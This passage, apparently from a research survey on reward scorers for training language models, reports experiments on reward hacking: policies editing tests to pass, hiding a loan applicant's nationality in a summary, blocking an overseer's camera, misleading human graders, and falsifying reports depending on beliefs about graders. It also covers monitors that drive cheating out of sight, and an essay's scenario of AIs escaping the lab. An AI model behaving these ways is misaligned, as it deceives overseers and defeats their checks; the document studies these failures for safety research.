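- add 0.3 if the search results contain information that helps to reach the true answer;
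- subtract 0.1 for every search so far, including this one.

A well-formed second search that finds the answer scores 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2, and a well-formed third search that finds nothing useful scores 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. The trainer sums these scores without discounting (γ = 1).

A program could do nearly all of this by checking the format, counting the searches, and looking for the true answer in the results. The judge is needed only when the results help without containing the answer, for instance when the question asks where a film's director was born and a page names the director. The experiment therefore shows that a judge's turn scores can work when the judge has an answer key and a mostly mechanical rubric. Without these aids, judging whether a turn was wise is much harder.

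Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 per search lowered accuracy, so a designer who uses such a penalty to stop a policy from collecting turn rewards can easily set it too high.

Wei and colleagues' PPO baseline with merged rewards used a program to check whether the results contained the answer, while their per-turn version used the judge. The gain could come from either the placement of the rewards or the scorer, because both changed together and Wei and colleagues did not run a comparison that would separate their effects. The abstract of an earlier version, *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), mentions both "verifiable" and judge-based turn rewards but reports no comparison between them.

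The experiments also included training policies on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After 300 training steps, PPO solved 38% of the puzzles with a final reward only, 51% with merged rewards and 66% with per-turn rewards. GRPO solved 8% with a final reward only and 26% with merged rewards. The choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as reward placement here, since PPO with only a final reward beat GRPO with merged rewards.

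### Discounting when only the last turn earns a reward

In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) applied discounting to mathematics problems that a policy solves by writing and running Python code over at most three turns. Their method, GTPO, gives 1 point for a right answer on the last turn and subtracts 0.1 for a formatting error on any turn. With γ = 0.9 and no formatting errors, a right answer on the third turn produces returns of 0.81 for the first turn, 0.9 for the second and 1 for the third.

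GTPO also gives partial credit to rollouts that end in a wrong answer. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, compares their code with the code in the group's successful rollouts. The last turn earns up to 0.5 points, depending on the average similarity. Unlike a correctness rule or a judge that assesses the reasoning, this scorer measures only similarity, so a wrong program can score well if it closely resembles a right one.

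Across five benchmarks, the full method scored 51.26% on average, against 49.78% for GRPO. A smaller set of runs on two benchmarks added the parts one at a time:

| Training method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one reward per rollout | 67.09 | 20.63 | 43.86 |
| Per-turn rewards, no discounting | 72.15 | 20.21 | 46.18 |
| Per-turn rewards with discounting | 69.94 | 20.63 | 45.29 |
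| Per-turn rewards with discounting and partial credit | 72.47 | 21.25 | 46.86 |

Per-turn rewards brought the largest gain, but some of it may come from a milder formatting penalty rather than better credit assignment. Under the GRPO baseline, one formatting error anywhere in a rollout cancels the entire reward for a right answer, while under GTPO it subtracts a tenth of a point.

Discounting lowered the average when Ding and colleagues added it without partial credit. They still conclude that discounting helps, because γ = 0.9 scored 46.86 in a separate comparison and γ = 1 (no discounting) scored 46.18. But the γ = 1 run has the same two benchmark scores as the run in the table that had neither discounting nor partial credit. If it is the same run, the comparison changed both discounting and partial credit. The differences are also under a point, and chance produced larger ones in some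 of El Mansouri and colleagues' runs.

The results for lower values of γ, averages of 45.14 at γ = 0.7 and 45.39 at γ = 0.5, are easier to explain. GTPO, like Kevin, compares the returns from all turns with one average. Suppose half of a group's rollouts succeed and all of them take three turns. With γ = 0.5, the turns of each successful rollout have returns of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the turns of the other rollouts have returns of zero, so the average is 0.29. The first turn of a successful rollout is below that average, so training discourages it. With γ = 0.9, the average is 0.45, and all three turns of a successful rollout are above it.

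Kevin could use a discount factor (γ) of 0.4 because many of its early turns earn rewards of their own. The best value therefore depends on how often the scorer can reward an intermediate turn.

### Simulating the rest of a conversation

A program usually cannot check whether a clarifying question was useful, because only the rest of the conversation will show it. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues estimate the value of a response by simulating what happens next:

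1. The policy writes a candidate response to the conversation so far.
2. A second language model plays the user. It knows the user's goal, which the policy has to discover, and it replies to the candidate.
3. The policy and the simulated user continue for a limited number of turns.
4. The scorer grades the whole conversation. A task metric measures the result, such as the share of tests that a program passes or the similarity of a document to a target text. A judge grades how well the policy interacted with the user, and a penalty grows with the number of tokens.
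5. The trainer repeats steps 2 to 4 several times and averages the grades.

For N simulated conversations, the estimate is

```
value of the response ≈ (1/N)·Σ [task metric + judge's grade − min(λ·tokens, 1)]
```

where λ sets the price of each token. The trainer can use this number as a reward in PPO, or use it to pick the better of two responses for training on preferences. It is an undiscounted estimate that stops at the end of the simulated window. Earlier turns also count in the grade, but all candidates share them, so they cannot determine which candidate does best.

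This avoids a weakness of asking a judge to predict how useful a question will be, because the reward depends on what happened after the question. It also takes much more computation. With three simulated conversations of two further exchanges each, scoring one response takes six user messages, six more policy responses and three judge verdicts, compared with one verdict if a judge graded the response directly. A group of eight responses takes 48 user messages, 48 more policy responses and 24 verdicts.

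Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on document writing, programming and mathematics. On average, task performance was 18.5% higher than the baselines', and a language-model judge rated the conversations 46.3% more interactive. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. These gains are smaller than the one the judge measured, but they are better evidence, because there would be no particular reason to expect a policy that had only learned to score well with the simulator and the judge to save real people time.

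The study tested the method as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the task metric, the judge or the simulated future. The benefits for short writing tasks may not carry over to conversations in which a user changes their mind or gives up.

The simulated user is effectively part of the reward function, so its errors affect training in the same way a judge's errors do. A simulator that always answers questions patiently and completely makes asking questions look more valuable than it is, and a policy trained with it may ask too many. The task metric cannot correct this because, even when it is accurate, it measures the outcome of an unrealistic conversation.

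Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a bias in *Flipping the Dialogue*. Developers usually simulate users by prompting an assistant model, which has been trained to be clear and helpful. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model on the user's side of real conversations. GPT-4o solved 57.4% of programming and mathematics tasks when this model played the user, and 74.6% when a prompted assistant did. They also found that better assistants do not make better simulated users. The experiment used fixed models, so the effect of training a policy against either simulator remains uncertain. However, the 17-point difference is larger than most of the gains from changing the scorer.

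### Removing future rewards from training

All the methods so far pass rewards back to earlier turns, so they can also reinforce a plan that exploits the scorer over several turns. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues propose to stop this by training each turn only on what it earns immediately, together with an overseer's view of how promising it is. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the return becomes

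```
R_t = r_t + approval(turn t)
```

The overseer may consider long-term consequences when approving a turn, but rewards from later turns never affect the training signal for that turn. Training reinforces a clever first step only if the overseer recognizes its value.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In the first, the policy writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the reward depends on whether the program passes those tests. Under ordinary training, the policy learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Suppose a program passes weak tests 95% of the time and thorough ones 60% of the time. With γ = 1, writing weak tests then earns 0.95 and writing thorough ones earns 0.60. Lowering γ to 0.4 reduces these returns to 0.38 and 0.24, so weak tests still earn more. Only γ = 0 removes their advantage, and the policy then learns to write whichever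 tests receive more approval.

In the second environment, the policy summarises a loan application and then uses the summary to decide on the loan. The summary should leave out the applicant's nationality, but the decisions that earn reward are biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the policy to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary and use it in the next step. A prompted language model served as the overseer in both tasks.

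The third environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera is supposed to end the episode after the first box, but more boxes earn more reward. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. It was not a language model, and its approval came from a calculation, not a judge.

Policies trained with MONA did not learn these multi-step tricks. They earned less training reward than the ordinary policies, as expected when the extra reward comes from cheating, but did better by the designers' intended standard. The overseer did not need to recognise the tricks, as long as it did not approve the first step because of a later payoff it had not foreseen.

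The same restriction can block good plans. In the kernel rollout above, the third turn failed and received no reward of its own, but discounting gave it 1.59 points because its method led to the fastest kernel two turns later. Under MONA, the turn would be rewarded only if the overseer could read the broken kernel and recognise that the approach was worth pursuing. An expert programmer might, but a weak judge could easily prefer a safe, slow kernel. How much performance MONA loses therefore depends on the overseer's foresight, and experiments with two-step tasks and a small grid only lightly test this dependence.

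MONA also cannot prevent cheating that earns reward within a single turn, such as copying the PyTorch code, and a policy can still learn to exploit errors in the overseer's approval. But those errors do not build up over a rollout. If a lenient overseer adds 0.1 to every turn, each return rises by 0.1 whether two turns remain or 30, so prolonging the task does not increase the return for the current turn.

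None of these experiments compares a program with a judge for scoring intermediate turns while keeping the policy, the multi-turn task and γ the same. Kevin's tasks would suit such an experiment. One copy of the policy could learn from the measured speed of each kernel and another from a judge that only reads the code. Running every kernel would provide a reference reward for both. Repeating the two runs at several values of γ would also show whether a judge's errors accumulate over turns as the arithmetic implies.

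## Experiments on honesty, cheating and other trained dispositions

Developers also use reinforcement learning to change dispositions, such as how readily a policy expresses uncertainty or whether it cheats when it could do so undetected. Dispositions are harder to score than skills because different dispositions can produce the same text. For example, a policy may write "I don't know" because it is unsure or because that answer earned reward earlier in training.

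### Rewards for stating the right confidence

One way to train a policy to be honest about its uncertainty is to have it give, with each answer, a probability that the answer is right. A check or a judge marks the answer, and a program then scores the stated probability against that mark. The program should use a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the policy states its true chance of being right.

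Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, list the formulas that three earlier methods use. One of the methods, RLCR, subtracts a squared error from the ordinary reward for a right answer:

```
reward = correct − (c − correct)²
```

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. Suppose the policy is right on 70% of questions of some kind. The expected penalty is then

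```
0.7·(1 − c)² + 0.3·c² = (c − 0.7)² + 0.21
```

The squared term on the right is zero only at c = 0.7, so the policy does best by stating 70%. The table compares this rule with a linear reward that seems just as reasonable, 1 minus the distance between c and *correct*.

| Stated confidence | Expected squared penalty | Expected RLCR reward | Expected linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
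| 70% | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The linear reward is highest at 100%, so it would teach the policy to claim certainty whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

The other two methods, SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt, also use proper scoring rules, but neither gives separate credit for being right. If such a reward trained the answer as well as the confidence, the policy could get the maximum reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. RLCR prevents this. When the stated confidence equals p, the chance of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward, and a deliberate error gets zero.

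The arithmetic is exact, but the marks it uses may be wrong. This policy is right 70% of the time. If the scorer accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, it accepts 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59% of the policy's answers. The policy then does best by stating 59% confidence instead of 70%.

### Paying for "I don't know"

A policy that always answers will give wrong answers to questions beyond its knowledge, even if it reports low confidence in them. To encourage abstention, Wei, Yang and colleagues designed TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the policy has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, which beats abstaining when p is above 50%.

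GRPO's groups of responses show how often the policy gets a question right, so the policy doesn't have to report its confidence. If one response in four abstains and the other three are wrong, the abstention has an advantage of +1.73. If the other three are right, its advantage is −1.73. An ordinary binary reward gives abstentions the same −1 as wrong answers, so the policy would learn nothing from the first group.

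The team trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. A language model compared the answers with the reference answers. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-way reward, judge | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward, judge | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
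| Three-way reward, rule-based checker | 0.0% | 3.6% | 96.4% |

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward lowered the rate of wrong answers by about 20 points and the rate of right answers by about 4. Wrong answers also fell on questions outside the training data. On MuSiQue, which requires several steps of research, they fell from 73.0% to 15.9%, while right answers rose from 12.5% to 15.0%. Two other judges gave similar scores on CRAG, so the policy had probably not just learned to produce answers that one judge scores highly.

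The last row is one of the clearest comparisons of the two kinds of scorer on a disposition. The policy almost entirely stopped answering when a rule-based checker replaced the judge. Wei, Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's ability to recognise partly correct answers, but their grading prompt allows only a 0 or a 1. A simpler explanation is that the checker rejected too many right answers. For example, the judge accepted "0" where the reference answer was that the singer Lizzo has never won the Grammy for Album of the Year, though she has two nominations. A string match would reject that answer.

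False negatives do more damage here than with right-or-wrong rewards, because they can change which policy is best. An abstention earns 0 however strict the checker is, while an answer earns less if the checker may reject it. The errors therefore move the point at which answering starts to pay:

| Scorer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 50% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers | 37.5% |
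| Rejects 20% of right answers | 62.5% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers | 100%, so never |

The rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected roughly half of the correct answers to science questions. A checker that strict would be enough to explain the collapse, although a single comparison cannot rule out other causes.

The designer can also move the threshold on purpose. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining raises it to 75%, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 25%. In training, the model abstained on 33.7% of questions and answered 15.8% wrongly with the reward, compared with 15.4% and 26.9% with the penalty. The team prefers the neutral setting because it scored best on their measure of truthfulness. But that measure is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what the neutral reward optimizes. A hospital that considers a wrong answer three times as bad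 as a right answer is good would want a threshold of 75%.

In a more elaborate version, the team sampled 256 responses to each training question and rewarded the policy for abstaining on questions it had never answered correctly. The truthfulness score fell from 37.2 to 32.7, probably because the list of these questions became outdated as the policy learned.

### A disputed case of learning to mislead

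Reference answers kept the TruthRL judge fairly reliable. Wen and colleagues studied training without them in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained policies on two tasks and asked people to evaluate the results. For questions about long stories, the policy chose one of two answers and argued for it, and a learned reward model scored the argument. For programming problems, a program scored the policy's code by running the two easiest tests. In both tasks, training made the policies better at convincing people but no better at the task.

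Many later papers cited this as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Researchers trying to build on the work then found serious problems in the story experiments. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, so the policy usually could not have determined the right answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward only how persuasive the argument was. When the researchers reran the training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

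They then switched to a policy with a longer context window, let it reason first, and gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy now rose along with the training reward. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it didn't fall during training as it had in the original experiment. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original drop.

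The critics repeated only the experiment with a general reward model, not the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues replied that many developers shorten texts, and that withholding the story imitates human graders who have no time to read a long source. This partly justifies withholding the story from the scorer, but it doesn't explain why the policy should lack it too. The story experiments are best read as showing what a policy learns when neither it nor its scorer can check the facts.

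The critique affects the programming result less. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics doubted that this explained most of the effect. Two easy tests are also a weak check, because a policy can pass them with a program that is wrong and hard for people to evaluate.

### What policies learn about their graders

A policy trained with a flawed scorer may learn a single trick, or it may become more likely to cheat in general. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which policies that graded their own work happened to find ways to cheat, received a reward and then cheated more often. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that such habits can generalize to deception and sabotage of research.

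Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two alignment problems behind incidents in which the company's models entered real computer systems without authorisation. One was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Such incidents cannot show which part of training was responsible, so controlled experiments are more informative.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for one such habit, reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A policy that always marks difficult tests to be skipped is reward hacking, but it may not be reward-seeking, because it may have learned only that one trick. A reward-seeking policy adapts to whatever it believes the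 grader rewards, so it behaves well for as long as it believes that good behaviour earns the reward.

In one example, a user asked a late training checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Examples like this are hard to turn into a measurement because a model may distrust claims in a prompt or act on a belief without writing it down.

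The team therefore changed what the models believed by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, that treated an invented fact as true. Earlier preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, had found that training a model on documents that merely discuss its reward hacking can make it hack more or less.

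A single set of documents would leave the result ambiguous. Suppose the documents state that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops in Python, and the model then writes more of them. It may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents may simply have brought them to mind. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model:

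- For the first copy, the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority wants loops.
- For the second copy, the grader rewards loops and the other authority wants comprehensions.

The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. The measure is

```
grader gap = comprehension rate of copy 1 − comprehension rate of copy 2
```

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, since the model might be influenced by neither authority or by both equally.

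The team applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over three features of coding style, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the corresponding gap stayed comparatively flat and near zero. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents.

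The same pattern appeared with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then cannot finish the task without it. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The two copies behaved much alike at the early checkpoint, but by the late one, honesty depended heavily on what each copy had learned about which behaviour graders reward.

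To check the method, the team applied it to models with known dispositions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. Its average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second reward-hacking model changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to reward-hack less strongly. The team also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the authority it had been trained to flatter.

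These checks support the measure, but the main result comes from a single training run, with no second run using a different scorer, so it cannot show whether programs or judges encourage reward-seeking more. Even a perfectly accurate scorer might encourage it, because a model that did whatever the grader rewards would still score well every time. In that case, better scoring would improve behaviour during training without ensuring that the improvement continues when the model believes nobody is grading.

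### Detecting cheating without penalising it

One way to discourage cheating is to add a monitor, a second program or judge that lowers the reward when it detects cheating. Ward and colleagues tested this on Countdown-Code, the number puzzle whose test the policy can edit. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Khalifa and colleagues' examples, after which it cheated on 4.7% of attempts. Their monitor detected every response that replaced the test with one that always passes. It missed responses that deleted the rule that each number must appear only once, and responses that substituted an easier puzzle.

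Without a monitor, the policy learned to replace the test on most attempts. With a penalty for detected cheating, it never replaced the test but deleted the rule on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the policy no longer cheated.

One of the team's toy tasks shows why this happens. The policy answers simple questions, and the flawed reward adds 0.1 for words like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but misses "indeed". The last column assumes a penalty of 1.

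| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Reward | Flagged? | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A banana is yellow." | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| "A banana is actually yellow." | 1.1 | Yes | 0.1 |
| "A banana is indeed yellow." | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |
| "A banana is actually green." | 0.1 | Yes | −0.9 |

The penalty left "indeed" as the best choice, and the policy learned to use it consistently. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor that works early in training may therefore stop detecting cheating later.

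Their alternative, GRAFT, keeps the monitor out of the reward and uses it to decide which parameters an update may change:

1. The trainer freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons, the "retain" adapter and the "forget" adapter.
2. The policy attempts the tasks with both adapters switched on and receives the ordinary, flawed reward.
3. If the monitor flags a response, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength. Other responses update both adapters.
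4. In separate "anchor" steps, the policy practises with only the retain adapter, on tasks that don't allow the same cheating.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

Detected and undetected cheating now earn the same reward, so nothing pushes the policy from one to the other.

GRAFT also leaves flagged responses out of the group average. Suppose two flagged cheats and one honest solution each earn 1, and an honest failure earns 0. The ordinary average is 0.75, which is 0.25 below the honest solution's reward and 0.75 above the failure's. Without the flagged responses, the average is 0.5, and the retain adapter learns as strongly from the honest solution as from the honest failure because their rewards are equally far from the average.

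During training, the policy replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. Once the team deleted the forget adapter, all kinds of cheating fell to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles that doesn't allow cheating, the policy's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When both adapters learned from every response, deleting one still left cheating on about 22% of attempts, so routing the updates was essential.

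Ward and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, in which the prompt invites the unwanted behaviour during training and the developer removes the invitation afterwards. The idea is that a policy is less likely to become more inclined to cheat in general if it cheats because the prompt invites it. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the policy solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. When only half of the tasks allowed cheating, the two methods did about equally well.

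It is less clear why GRAFT removes cheating that the monitor never detected. In Countdown-Code, the policy had a detectable trick that already earned full reward, so it had little to gain from finding others. That cannot explain the results on some of the toy tasks, where the policy kept using undetectable tricks throughout training and deleting the forget adapter still suppressed them. The forget adapter may already make those tricks likely, so that rewarding them changes the retain adapter very little, or it may contain general features of cheating that absorb most of the update. Ward and colleagues have only weak evidence for either explanation.

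A related experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. The model trained with GRAFT, one of the methods tested, never cheated on 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to cheat. Qwen3-32B without this fine-tuning cheated on about 30% of the tasks under that prompt. Each method had only one training run, and ignoring an explicit instruction may be undesirable.

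Policies trained with GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than policies trained with a penalty. Some of what the policy learns about the task may end up in the forget adapter, and if the policy starts cheating on every attempt, it has no honest solutions to learn from. Without the anchor steps, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six toy tasks.

Ward and colleagues also used simple rules as monitors, in tasks they chose because penalties fail there. A language-model judge with subtler blind spots might behave differently. A developer with several monitors could use the reliable ones to lower the reward and the weaker ones to route updates.

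### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

*Reward Function Design*, an essay on how to motivate future AI systems, presents the failure of penalties as part of a wider problem. It calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and their effects. Test suites and judges that read responses both supply rewards of this kind. The essay argues that punishing lies gives the policy the same training signal as punishing only the lies that get caught.

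A small example shows how this could shape a disposition. Suppose the policy gains 1 point for each lie the scorer accepts and loses 1 point for each lie the scorer catches. The scorer catches every lie except on one question in ten, and the policy can recognise those questions.

| Disposition | Average gain from lying, per question |
|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 |
| Always lie | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| Lie only where the scorer cannot catch it | +0.1 |

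The honest policy and the selective liar behave identically on nine questions in ten, so no reward on those questions can favour honesty. On the remaining tenth, where the scorer misses lies, the selective liar gets more reward. A more accurate scorer would miss lies on fewer questions, but lying would still get more reward on those.

The essay predicts that training will therefore produce policies that cooperate when observed and break rules when they can do so safely. It expects that such a system would eventually copy itself out of the laboratory in secret and gather power. The argument is mainly about a hypothetical AI that learns the way a brain does. The essay extends it to language models only if their competence comes mostly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

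The calculation assumes that the policy can recognise the unguarded questions. If the scorer missed a random tenth of lies, each lie would lose 0.8 points on average, and the policy would score best by always being honest. A developer can therefore weaken the incentive to lie by making gaps hard to predict, for example with surprise audits by a more expensive grader. In Countdown-Code the gaps were predictable, because the monitor missed the same tricks every time.

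Training also doesn't find every lie that would earn reward. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a rare phrase could disappear even though it always earned full reward. A language model starts with habits from pretraining, and a few uncaught violations may teach it a narrow trick without making it generally deceptive. The step from small violations to large-scale scheming is the least tested part of the argument. The o3 results support an intermediate step, because the model's honesty came to depend on its beliefs about the grader, but they come from checkpoints without safety training.

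Proper scoring rules provide a more theoretical objection. They use only the policy's visible answer and stated confidence, yet the policy scores best by revealing something hidden, its own chance of being right. This works because someone eventually marks the answer. A reward for behaviour can therefore encourage honesty about hidden things if the scorer can later check the facts, but it fails if the scorer never can, such as when a policy copies a leaked answer and claims to have worked it out.

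The essay favors a reward that also depends on what happens inside the system, and it cites human social motives as evidence that this is possible. Most people would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens for a trivial benefit, even if nobody would ever know. The essay attributes this partly to a reward people get from merely imagining how others would see them. For a language model, the closest equivalent would be a scorer that takes the model's internal activations as input. But that scorer would also make mistakes, and a policy trained on its scores could learn activation patterns that the scorer misclassifies.

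The essay also discusses stopping the training of motives before they adapt to the reward's errors. It argues that halting all such learning at once would be too crude, and that more selective versions would create other problems, such as motives that depend on the order of a system's experiences.

In GRAFT, the reward still depends only on behaviour, but the developer also controls where the policy stores what it learns. MONA changes the reward instead, but this removes only the incentive to prepare a deception over several turns.

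## Scorers in the training of released models

Companies that train large models rarely publish comparisons in which only the scorer changes, but many describe the scorers they use. OpenAI has twice explained how a reward led its models to develop an unwanted habit.

### DeepSeek-R1

To train R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek used programs to score answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company avoided learned reward models on these tasks because of the risk of reward hacking, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process.

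General requests had no answer to match, so DeepSeek trained two reward models for them. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared. DeepSeek dropped pairs with similar scores and kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't just learn to favour long answers. The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

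The safety model scored the policy's reasoning as well as its final summary. The helpfulness model scored only the summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. Some interference was still unavoidable, because GRPO applies the same advantage to the reasoning as to the summary.

DeepSeek ran the last stage of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps and used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because it had found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The later rubric experiments, in which quality peaked and then fell, suggest that this was a sensible precaution.

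### Technical reports from 2026

Developers have since used language models for a larger share of the scoring. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe general-purpose models from the Chinese companies StepFun, Z.ai and DeepSeek. *AgentOmnia* (2026) is about models that carry out long tasks with tools, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) about a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions.

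| Report | What programs score | What language models score |
|---|---|---|
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Logic, instruction following, code | Science and mathematics answers; open-ended responses, compared with a fixed reference; search results; written reports, using a rubric |
| *GLM-5* | Requirements of general requests that a fixed rule can express | Other qualities of general responses |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Tasks that are easy to verify; length | Tasks that are hard to verify, using rubrics |
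| *AgentOmnia* | Required formats and answers that code can match | Conduct over long tasks, using rubrics; cases where a rule-based check fails to run |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Predictions that come with their own checking code | All predictions, on five criteria |

The reports differ on how to score mathematics and science. DeepSeek used rules for R1's mathematics, while StepFun uses a judge. StepFun compared the judge with the rule-based Math-Verify over 450 training steps and found that the judge did 2.0% better on average. This is consistent with the gains Huang and colleagues found with hybrid scorers, though the difference is small enough that chance could explain much of it. For GLM-5's reasoning tasks, Z.ai chose a judge or some other evaluation system for each domain and source of questions, and converted every verdict into a pass or a fail.

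They also differ on reward models that output only a number. Z.ai still uses them for general requests, alongside rules and judges that write out an evaluation. It considers rules precise but narrow. It says number-only models give steady scores efficiently but are easier to hack, while judges that write evaluations are harder to hack but less consistent. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a policy learned to mislead reasoning judges too, which is a reason to doubt that written evaluations make judges harder to hack.

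For V4, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output only a number. The policy grades responses to tasks that are hard to verify, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scores very robust and requires few human labels. But a policy that grades its own answers may miss the errors it made in them, and IBM Research described policies that learned to cheat when they graded themselves.

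For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then trained the final model to imitate them, rather than training it with reinforcement learning on a mixture of all the tasks. This avoids balancing every reward in a single run, but the final model could copy bad behaviour that a specialist learned from its scorer.

AgentOmnia's developers send a response to a judge if the rule-based check crashes. This should prevent some false negatives. For example, one of Xin's checkers returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers, which would be false negatives without a fallback. But a policy could learn to crash the check so that its work is graded by the judge, which is easier to fool.

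In Qwen-AgentWorld, the judge gives marks from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the trainer multiplies the average by 5. The checking code gives 0 or 25. The developers weight the judge's score at 0.9 and the code's at 0.1, and describe the code as an anchor against reward hacking. If those weights apply to a single response, failing the check loses 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points, while raising the judge's average mark by 1 gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A policy that could mislead the judge into raising its average mark by 1 would therefore gain reward overall even if it failed the check.

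### Goblins in OpenAI's models

Some effects of a scorer become noticeable only after a model is released. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such effect, a habit that appeared in several generations of models.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

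The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that personality.

The personality's instructions explain part of this, since they called for playful language and an enjoyment of the world's strangeness. To look for other causes, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't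 specify whether this reward came from a prompted judge, a trained reward model or something else.

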